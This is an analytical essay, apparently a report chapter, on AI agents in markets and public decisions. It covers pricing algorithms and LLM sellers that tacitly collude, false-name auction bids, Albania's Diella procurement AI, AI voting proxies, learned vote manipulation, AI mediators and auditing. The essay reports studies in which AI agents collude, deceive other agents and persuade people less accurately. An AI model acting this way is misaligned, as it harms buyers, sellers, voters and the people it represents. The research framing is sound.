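At the competitive price, neither firm can gain by changing its price. At the monopoly price, the first firm can earn about 7.5 more in a round by cutting its price. If the rival responds with a price war, each round at the competitive price costs the first firm 11.5, so even a short punishment makes the cut unprofitable for a firm that cares about the next round.

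Whether high prices come from threats or mistakes affects how long they last. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that firms would quickly drop software that misses easy profits, but would have no reason to drop software that keeps prices high through a credible threat.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning in this market. Each seller's program keeps a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge in every situation. It can choose from 15 prices, and a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells. After each round the program updates one cell:

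new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new situation)

Here α sets the speed of learning, and δ is the weight on the future. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, suppose a cell holds 500, the round brings a profit of 33.8, and the best cell in the new situation holds 600. The new value is 0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × (33.8 + 570), or about 516. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest value.

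The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the average gain was between 0.7 and 0.9. The gain fell with more competitors, but collusion remained substantial with three or four firms.

Several results suggest that the threat of punishment kept prices high. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Most of the profit gain disappeared when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not punish price cuts. The gain also fell from over 0.8 to 0.16 when the researchers lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, which made future punishment matter less. In one setting that they examined closely, both programs were playing a best response to each other in about half of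 the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect play was about 0.2%.

The main practical objection is that the programs take a long time to settle. At the midpoint of the settings tested, they took 850,000 rounds on average, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices start to rise much earlier, but they leave the time scale as an open issue.

A more basic objection is that some of these high prices are mistakes. Calvano and colleagues discuss earlier experiments by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than far-sighted ones, although programs without memory or foresight cannot threaten to retaliate. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work that traces seemingly collusive results to too little experimentation or to the structure of the learning rule, and a finding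 by Asker and colleagues that prices depend on whether a program learns what its other possible prices would have earned.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning algorithms against one another in a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB had reached competitive prices. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed near the highest allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits and does not track the rival's price, so the high prices look more like a failure to learn than the result of a threat to retaliate against price cuts.

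Low learning regret does not guarantee competitive prices either, because two no-regret algorithms can in theory keep prices above the competitive level, as in the earlier example of two agents whose bids always matched. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that a stricter standard, no swap regret, prevents this in their market. An algorithm meets this standard if it could not have done much better by replacing every use of one price with some other price. When the algorithms meet it, profits fall to the margin of a single price step.

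Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Lee cites Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This suggests that the programs affected each other, since software that merely estimated demand better should have helped a lone adopter too. But as Calvano and colleagues note, firms rarely disclose what software they use, so the study can't show whether the stations' programs had learned to punish price cuts or had failed to look for profitable ones.

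### Sellers built on language models

The objection about time does not apply to language models, because they need no training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of two-firm market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers asked the agents to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or explaining how demand worked. The agents could communicate only through prices.

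The experiment compared two sets of instructions for the pricing agents, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to explore different strategies. The first repeated that it should not undermine profitability, and the second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level under both. They were much higher under the first, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits there came close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents with either instruction always answered that a lower price would sell more, so the difference did not come from what they knew.

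In theory, agents told to prefer earlier profits to later ones should be less deterred by the threat of future punishment. When Fish and colleagues added this preference to the undercutting instructions, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers edited the agents' notes. They returned a run to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average, against a monopoly mark-up of about 0.92. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The edit also erased the agent's other notes, but that cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The effect is small, but it shows that what the agents write about price wars influences what they charge.

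The evidence that the agents punish price cuts is weaker. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent cut its own by about 0.01 on average in the next round. If a seller cut its price from 1.93 to 1.65 and kept it there, a rival responding at that rate would eventually lower its price to about 1.87. The first seller would then earn about 39 per round instead of 34, so the response would not deter the cut. The agents might react more strongly to a large cut, which they seldom faced, so the better-supported explanation is that they avoided cuts because they expected a price war.

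In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.2, a profit gain of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 still priced above the competitive level, but its profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's under the same instructions.

Fish and colleagues also ran repeated first-price auctions between two GPT-4 bidders who valued the item equally. Competition should push both bids up to the full value. Bidders each earned 11.5% of the item's value on average when their instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often. An auctioneer could lose revenue because of one sentence in instructions it never sees. Asking the agent would not reveal the problem, since ChatGPT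 said no when the researchers asked it in 2024 whether it would lead a merchant to collude.

### Newer models and mixed markets

Two copies of one model may coordinate easily because they respond similarly, but real competitors may buy different software. Lee tested this with four sellers instead of two, which lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, the cheapest that each company offered, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds.

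| Sellers | Price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The GPT sellers charged more than a monopolist would, and so many customers stopped buying that the sellers earned less than competitive profits. An authority that looked only at profits would have mistaken this for competition. In four of the Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00, the price they had all posted in the first round, and earned less than half the competitive profit. They described this in their notes as a stable cooperative arrangement.

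These high prices do not seem to depend on punishment. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude sellers at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds, then mostly stopped changing them. After that, a Gemini or Claude seller responded to a new undercut with a cut of its own only about one time in five. A seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three held theirs would have raised its profit from 20 to 34 per 100 customers. The high prices therefore seem to result from sellers starting high and mistakenly ending their search too soon, which is profitable for the group.

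Mixing models had no consistent effect on collusion. Lee reports that the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Within mixed markets, sellers that kept prices high earned less than those that priced slightly below them. Gemini raised prices most but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, so the seller that raises prices may not be the one that profits.

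*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more ways to disrupt high prices. Two agents based on DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% above the competitive price when their instructions gave them a long horizon. This markup fell to 10% when one agent focused only on the short term, and to 7% when one had less data on past prices. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program reduced it to between 2% and 8%. With three sellers the markup was 36%, with four it was 11%, and with five it was 3%.

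The result depends on the model as well as the number of sellers. Lee's four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% above the competitive price, close to Keppo and colleagues' figure for four sellers, but the four Claude sellers charged 44% above it. Differences in ability between sellers may even help keep prices high. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the larger one led, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level.

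Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, models that read the full price history and set one price per round kept prices high, even though all customers bought from the cheapest seller. When the models read a summary and issued a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds, prices between two such sellers moved towards the competitive level. An auditor therefore could not predict the result from the model and its instructions alone.

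Evidence on the newest models is thin. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a pilot with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna in the two-firm market, where prices settled in a collusive range in three of five runs. The researchers then continued each of those three runs for ten more rounds in three ways. Prices stayed in the collusive range for all 30 rounds when both sellers remained, for 9 of 30 when a fresh agent replaced one seller, and for 1 of 30 when fresh agents replaced both. Replacing sellers ended the coordination but raised prices further, because the newcomers opened near the highest price allowed.

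### One bidder under several names

A bidder can also gain by making false-name bids, which are bids placed under additional identities. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara analysed these bids in a 2004 article and described them as a new fraud in internet auctions. False-name bids matter most in combinatorial auctions, where participants bid on sets of items.

The standard strategyproof design for such sales is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. It follows Clarke and Groves's rule that the allocation with the highest total value wins and each bidder pays for the harm their presence does to everyone else:

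payment = (the most the others could get in total if this bidder were absent) − (what the others get in the chosen allocation).

Suppose a seller offers two neighbouring plots of land. A builder values the pair at 10 but a single plot at nothing. A gardener values each plot at 4, or 8 for both. If both bid honestly, the builder wins with a bid of 10, pays 8 and gains 2.

The gardener now registers under two names, and each name bids 10 on a different plot. The two bids total 20, so both names win. Without the first name, the others could get at most 10, whether both plots went to the builder or one went to the second name. They also get 10 in the chosen allocation, because the second name wins a plot it claims to value at 10. The first name therefore pays 10 − 10 = 0, and so does the second. The gardener gets land worth 8 for free, the seller's revenue falls from 8 to 0, and the land goes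 to the person who values it less.

If the gardener had made the same bids under one name, the gardener would have paid 10 for land worth 8, because the builder could get 10 without the gardener and gets nothing with the gardener present. With two names, each bid hides the harm that the other does to the builder.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* shows that a bidder never gains from using false names in a VCG auction if the combined valuation of all the other bidders has decreasing marginal value, meaning that an extra item never adds more value when they already hold more items. The builder breaks this condition, since the first plot adds nothing and the second adds 10. The paper also shows that the group can fail the condition even when every bidder meets it individually, so an operator can't always rule out gains from false names by checking bidders one at a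 time.

*False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies bidders who can abandon some of their identities after seeing the result, which makes the fraud more powerful. Suppose the gardener wants only the first plot, and someone else offers 3 for the second. The gardener would win the second plot under a second name and owe 3 for it. If the gardener can abandon that name without paying, they keep the first plot for nothing.

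Bidding under false names is risky for a person who has to guess the other bids. If the builder had valued the pair at 19, each of the gardener's names would have paid 9, a total of 18 for land worth 8. Software reduces that risk in repeated sales because it can learn how rivals bid and try many combinations. It also makes it easier to maintain several plausible participants, each with its own account, history and writing style.

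### What a second identity should cost

The simplest answer is a fee for each identity, but a flat fee can't stop the gardener without also driving away the honest builder. The gardener gains 8 by bidding under two names, so the fee must be at least 4 per name to make the fraud pointless. The builder gains only 2 and would stay away at any fee above that. A deposit that the operator returns after the sale would not deter the gardener either, since the gardener honours the bids made under both names.

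A better scheme makes it easy to get one identity but hard to get a second. A proof of personhood does this by checking that each account belongs to a different living person, ideally without revealing who that person is. The gardener could then register once easily but would need someone else's credential for the second name. The check has to apply to users rather than agents, because one person can legitimately run several agents. The operator must also add together the bids of all agents that work for the same user, so that the gardener's two names count as one bidder who would pay 10.

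People can lend or sell credentials that prove each bidder is a distinct person, which turns false-name bidding into collusion between real people. These credentials also don't suit business auctions, which need records of ownership instead because one owner can control several companies. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifiable credentials as part of the infrastructure for markets of AI agents, but a credential can establish who an agent works for without showing that its bids are independent.

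An operator could instead remove the benefit of extra names by selling the two plots only as a pair in a second-price auction. The builder would win for 8, and a second bid from the gardener could only raise the price. However, this rule can create less value when different people want the plots. If two neighbours each valued one plot at 6, giving them a plot each would create a value of 12, but the builder would win the pair with a bid of 10.

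### Lies, reputations and penalties

Strategyproofness takes each participant's value as given, so it offers no protection against someone who changes that value by lying. Suppose the first bidder's agent convinces the second bidder's agent that the item is damaged, and the second bidder's estimate drops from 7 to 3. The second bidder honestly bids 3, and the price falls to 4. The first bidder gets the same price as the ring did, but without paying anyone.

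In published cases, agents have misled others or colluded when they could talk. In Project Deal, Claude falsely claimed to have just moved house, though this did not seem to serve the user. In the Microsoft-led marketplace experiments, false credentials and reviews written by the researchers diverted payments from some models. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Andon Labs, which has AI agents run a simulated vending business. The agents could communicate in ways other than setting prices, and they used this to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* did not allow such communication, so its results may understate collusion between agents that can send messages.

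Deception can also come from sellers and platforms together, without any agreement between them for an authority to find. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, which leaves the buyer worse off.

Reputation can make honesty more profitable than cheating if participants meet repeatedly and keep their names. Suppose that honest trading earns an agent 1 per round, and cheating earns 5 once but makes everyone refuse to trade with it afterwards. Honest trading then earns more in total if there are more than five rounds. But if new names are free, the agent can cheat under a new one each round and earn 5 every time. Honest trading does as well only if a new name costs at least 4. Identity checks therefore protect reputation systems as well as auctions.

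The fine needed to deter cheating similarly depends on the chance of detection. An agent that gains 4 by cheating and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught will be deterred only by a fine above 40, assuming that the agent, or the user who instructs it, takes the expected fine into account.

Limited experimental evidence suggests that outside enforcement works better than instructions not to collude. *Institutional AI* compared three arrangements in simulated two-firm markets where sellers chose quantities, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Lee, an external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, but a ban written into the agents' instructions did not. However, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so a ban may work for some models and markets. A firm would need to test a ban in its intended market before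 relying on it.

Cooperation can also survive some deliberate sabotage. In a simulated market of 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, mediation worked best of eight arrangements as disruptive traders joined over 200 rounds. Researchers then repeatedly rewrote the disruptive agents' instructions to make those agents more damaging. The best attack reduced honest traders' gains by 13.3% but did not make the market collapse. The researchers optimised these attacks only against mediation, so the result doesn't show how the other arrangements would have held up under a comparable attack.

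## AI in voting and public spending

Outside enforcement protects a market only if the enforcer is honest. In public procurement, the enforcer is an official who may take bribes to write a specification that only one firm meets, leak a rival's price or disqualify the cheapest bidder. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes his aim of "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption."

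Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online service portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026).

### The argument that an AI official cannot be corrupted

The argument has three premises:

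1. The AI has no private interests, so nobody can offer it anything.
2. The people who control it cannot bend its decisions.
3. Outsiders can check what it decides.

Rama's public case relied mostly on the first. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that he called Albania "a country of cousins", where everyone knows someone, and said that technology has no friends and accepts no coffees. This is a serious point, since even honest officials find it hard to be impartial in a small country. The premise is also true in the ordinary sense, because a language model has no relatives or bank account.

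A supplier can also obtain a favorable decision without a bribe, by exploiting how a model responds to writing style or hidden instructions. The supplier then needs no accomplice, and investigators have no payment to trace.

The second premise concerns the people who run such a system, who can change its instructions, its data or the underlying model. In December 2025 AKSHI's director and deputy director were under house arrest (Tirana Times, *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, 2025). Prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that systematically rigged the agency's tenders. Both face charges, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets linked to the alleged scheme (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). As of August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone. Diella's development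 was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reported in September that there was no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing.

The case is therefore no evidence that anyone corrupted Diella. It does show why the premise needs its own support, since an AI official is only as hard to corrupt as the people who can alter it. Concentrating decisions in one system also changes the risk. If 100 officials each run one tender and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, five tenders will be rigged on average, and there is almost no chance that all of them will be. If one system runs all 100 tenders and has a 5% chance of being compromised, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that every tender is rigged and a 95% chance that none are. But guarding one program may be easier than watching 100 officials, provided that somebody independent guards it.

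The third premise could make up for a weakness in the second, because an agency that expects outsiders to catch it has less reason to cheat. In September 2025 the Albanian government gave no details about human oversight or the risk of manipulation. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two Albanian civil-society organisations, found that the country's existing AI rules gave technical guidance but set no clear legal duties and had no mechanism for oversight or liability.

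### Diella's status in late 2026

In September 2026, a year after Diella's appointment, reporters from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that its role in tenders remained unclear, according to ABC Color. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told them that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. Diella was already working on e-Albania, where UDN's *阿爾巴尼亞AI助理升級 民眾語音申辦服務更輕鬆* describes a new version that takes spoken requests, fills in forms and issues official documents.

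Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November 2026, as Kalemi (2026) reported the same day in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. According to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every stage, but people will still make the decisions. Diella would compile a file on each firm from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Rama said the government was ready to start building the system.

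He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will work on a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. Albeu quotes him as saying the process will be "manually auditable", so that losing bidders can check every page themselves. Manual checks suit steps with one right answer, such as whether a firm's tax certificate was valid or its prices add up. They are less useful for judging quality. If a language model gave a tender 64 points, the bidder cannot tell from the file whether the same offer in different words would have got 71. To find out, someone would have to run the same model on the reworded offer with the same instructions.

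Leaving decisions to people brings the plan into line with a ruling by Albania's Constitutional Court. On 8 October 2026 the court dismissed a challenge by 39 opposition MPs to the decrees that mention Diella. Its notice, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), states that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The full ruling followed on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* summarises it as finding that Diella is a platform without legal personality and holds no constitutional office, and that responsibility stays with the official who holds the power by law. Two judges dissented, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

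This answers the question of who is responsible, but it gives up the original argument, because the officials who make the final decisions may have relatives they could favour. It is still plausible that software that flags suspicious tenders makes it harder for a corrupt official to act unnoticed, but nobody has yet tested this on Diella. In 24 Orë's *Rama*, Rama still describes a procurement process carried out entirely by AI as his dream, and calls it complicated. In March 2026 he had set 2027 as the year for completing the reform, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026).

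Even if all three premises held, they would cover only the steps that the AI carries out. Prosecutors allege that the suspects in the AKSHI case used threats and violence to make competing firms withdraw their appeals. In the earlier example, three contractors can do a job at costs of 4, 7 and 10, and the cheapest wins and receives 7. If someone frightens the second contractor into staying away, an honest operator will pay the first one 10. When only one firm bids, an impartial evaluator can reject the bid but has no other to compare it with. By Rama's own figures, 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 attracted a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union.

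### Voting proxies

A city can also allocate public money by letting residents vote on which projects to fund. Few residents have time to study every proposal, and some researchers have suggested that AI could vote on their behalf. A voting proxy is a program that predicts how a particular person would vote on a proposal and casts that vote for them. Its individual accuracy is the share of proposals on which it votes as that person would have.

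How accurately language models predict people's political choices depends heavily on the question. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave the language model GPT-3 short descriptions of American survey respondents and asked it to predict their presidential vote. It matched roughly 85–90% of their reported choices, but did much worse for people who leaned towards neither party. For most of the others, party loyalty nearly determines their vote. Choices among specific policies are harder to predict. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, trained models on Brazilians' choices among proposals from the 2022 presidential candidates. The models correctly predicted 69–76% of individual choices outside the training data, and were more accurate for liberal and university-educated participants.

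People don't always answer consistently either, which limits how accurate any proxy can be. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and other researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model matched about 69% of each person's answers to a standard social survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. All of these results come from models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may come closer to that limit.

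Proxy errors do more damage when they are uneven across groups than when they are spread evenly. Suppose 500 graduates all oppose a proposal and 500 other residents all support it, so the vote would be tied if everyone voted in person. If proxies are right for 80% of the graduates and 65% of the others, they cast 425 votes in favour (325 correctly for supporters and 100 wrongly for graduates) and 575 against. The proposal loses because the proxies predict the graduates' votes more accurately. A proxy that predicts from past opinions also can't reflect what a person would have concluded after hearing the arguments.

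AI voting has gone furthest in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online organisations whose members vote with tradable digital tokens. Turnout is often low, and members can already delegate their votes to other people, so delegating to an AI is a small step. *DAO-AI* (2025) built an AI voter and tested it on more than 3,000 past proposals, and its votes largely agreed with the members' decisions. This is a weak test of judgement if most proposals pass easily, because a program that always voted yes would also agree with most decisions.

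When each token carries one vote, people gain no extra votes by creating false identities, because 100 tokens split among ten accounts still give 100 votes. But wealth then determines influence, and a popular AI delegate can collect votes from many holders without owning any tokens. If anyone can submit a proposal, they can also use its text to influence the delegate, which then casts all of those votes the same way.

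### A thousand proxies, two opinions

If 1,000 people use proxies built on the same model, the organisation counts 1,000 votes, but many of the proxies' mistakes will be the same. The correlation between two proxies' votes is 0 if one gives no information about the other, and 1 if they always agree. When n votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

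(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 votes with a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 / 500.5, or about 2.

| Number of proxies | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
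| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Adding proxies soon stops helping, because m can never exceed 1/ρ. Correlation can harm a majority vote even more. Suppose each proxy judges correctly with probability 0.7 whether a proposal will work. The majority of 1,000 independent proxies would almost never be wrong. Now suppose each proxy follows a judgement from the shared model with probability 0.71 and otherwise judges independently, which produces a correlation of 0.5. About 91% of the proxies are right when the shared judgement is right, but only about 21% are when it is wrong. The majority is therefore right 70% of the time, the same as a single proxy, while a majority of three independent proxies would be right 78% of the time.

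Correlation between proxies' votes is harmless when it comes from the users' own preferences. If 900 of 1,000 members want a proposal to pass, their proxies should agree. Errors that the proxies share are dangerous. Suppose 520 members support a proposal and 480 oppose it, and each proxy misrepresents its user with probability 10%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out and reverse the result only about 4% of the time. If a quirk of the model turns 10% of the supporters into opponents and no opponents into supporters, the proposal always fails, by 468 votes to 532.

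Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Identity checks don't solve this problem, because all 1,000 users are real people.

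### Learning to manipulate a vote

A proxy might also vote strategically. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that nearly every voting rule sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. But voters have to work out which false ballot would help them, and they rarely know how everyone else will vote. Software may be better than people at working this out.

Such a lie can be simple under the Borda count. With four candidates, each ballot gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and 0 to its last. Suppose three voters rank the candidates B, A, C, D, and a fourth ranks them A, B, D, C. A fifth voter prefers A, then B, C and D. If this voter is honest, B beats A by 13 points to 12. If the voter instead ranks them A, C, D, B, then A wins by 12 points to 11. The voter only needs to know that B is A's main rival.

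In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit tested how easily neural networks learn to manipulate elections by voting dishonestly. They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes to cast one ballot in elections with 5–21 voters and 3–6 candidates. The tests covered eight voting rules and six kinds of partial information about the other ballots. They measured whether a network did better on average than it would have by voting honestly.

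Borda was highly manipulable even with limited information. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, resisted manipulation by the networks well, although a manipulator with full information could gain quite a lot by exploiting it. The networks probably struggled because whether a dishonest ballot helps depends on the order of elimination, which is hard to predict from partial information. Instant runoff could therefore become easier to manipulate if proxies had better forecasts of the other ballots.

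The two most resistant rules overall, Minimax and Split Cycle, compare candidates in pairs. Both elect the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, if there is one. Otherwise, Minimax chooses the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle discards the narrowest defeat in each cycle (for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). In the five-voter example, B beats A by three votes to two whatever the fifth voter does, so lying does not help that voter.

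These elections had about as many voters as a committee. In a city-wide vote, one ballot almost never changes the result, so an individual user has little to gain from a strategic proxy. But a company that ran proxies for thousands of people could change all of their ballots at once. The experiments don't measure what effect that would have.

### Whoever writes the options

The result of a vote also depends on which options are on the ballot. Suppose five residents want a city to spend 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 million on a park, and each votes for the option closer to the amount they want. An official who wants a large park can offer 8 or 1 million, and 8 wins by three votes to two. An official who wants a small park can offer 2 or 9 million, and 2 wins by the same margin. Each official gets the result they want even though everyone votes honestly. A language model that drafts the options for a group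 can influence the result in the same way.

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is the best-known AI mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind describe it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine these predicted rankings and shows the group the winning statements. The members criticise the statement they prefer, and the system revises it using their comments.

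The middle step is an election among voting proxies, so the concerns about proxies apply to it too. If the second model misjudges what a minority of the group wants, the members never see the draft that minority would have preferred, and so can't comment on it. They can still reject the drafts they do see, which limits the damage.

Across experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together afterwards, and the revised statements gave weight to dissenting comments as well as the majority's position. However, the human mediators were other participants, and a professional might have done better. The system also does not check facts.

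One statement can't represent a divided population, so generative social choice, which Sara Fish, Ariel Procaccia and other researchers introduced in 2023, produces several. If five statements will represent 100 residents, any group of 20 is large enough to deserve one. The procedure uses a language model to search for the statement that some group of 20 would rate most highly, judged by the lowest rating in the group. It assigns the statement to those 20 and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

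The result guarantees that no group of 20 or more could name another statement that they all rate at or above some level, such as 4 out of 5, while all rating their assigned statement below it. In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, a large majority of 100 American participants felt well represented by the five statements.

The proof assumes that the model finds the best possible statement and predicts ratings correctly. If the model never drafts a statement that a group of 20 would have wanted, the procedure cannot detect the omission. The guarantee therefore constrains only the steps after drafting, and the model can still influence the result through what it drafts. A simple safeguard is to let anyone add an option. In the park example, a resident could propose 5 million, which beats 8, 1, 2 and 9 million in a straight vote.

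That safeguard does not protect against persuasion, and the evidence that AI systems are persuasive has become much stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

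The models in these experiments were instructed to persuade, whereas the Habermas Machine was trained to write statements that the group would endorse. The experiments show what a mediator could do if its operator wanted a particular result, not that the Habermas Machine did this. But a group's views may converge because its members found common ground or because the mediator persuaded them, and the convergence looks the same in both cases. If an assistant persuades the resident who wanted to spend 5 million that the park deserves 8 million, then 8 million beats any other figure that could be proposed.

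## Testing and monitoring mechanisms that involve AI

Persuasion by an AI mediator is hard to detect from outside, but other failures are easier to measure. An auditor can check a rule for profitable lies before it is used, test it in a simulated market, examine records of real sales, or monitor the market and punish misconduct as it happens.

### Searching for profitable lies

The most direct way to test a rule is to look for false bids that earn a bidder more than honest ones. The auditor must be able to run the rule on any set of reports, which usually requires the operator's cooperation, but doesn't need to know its inner workings. For many sets of values, the auditor compares a bidder's gain from bidding honestly with its gain from various false bids, holding the other bids fixed. The largest improvement over honest bidding is an estimate of incentive regret, which may be too low but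 not too high.

Suppose a platform has trained a network to sell one item to two bidders with values between 0 and 10. The network behaves like a second-price auction, except that a winner who bids between 8.40 and 8.45 pays 3 less. An auditor draws 1,000 pairs of values and tries every whole-number bid from 0 to 10 for the first bidder. None of these 11,000 bids earns the bidder more than bidding the true value, so the auditor reports no profitable lie.

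After an audit, a bidder's software tries bids in one-cent steps. The bidder's value is 10 and the rival bids 7, so an honest bid of 10 gains 3. A bid of 8.42 wins at a price of 4 and gains 6. The auditor's figures were correct but covered only the false bids the auditor had tried.

Random bids would have worked better. Each has a 0.5% chance of landing in the discounted range, so 200 of them would all miss it about 37% of the time, and 919 would all miss it 1% of the time. If bidders reported values for two items and the discount required both bids to fall in such a range, it would take 40,000 random tries on average to find it. RegretNet's training moves a bid in whatever direction raises the payoff, which wouldn't help here because the payoff is flat on either side of the discounted range.

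The comparison can also be wrong. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) criticises a simulated incentive test in which every participant exaggerated at once. Suppose a city divides 100 units between two districts in proportion to what they claim to need, and each needs 50. If both double their claims, each still gets 50 and lying seems pointless. If only one does, it gets about 67. The paper also criticises the test for reporting the average gain from one kind of lie instead of the largest gain from any.

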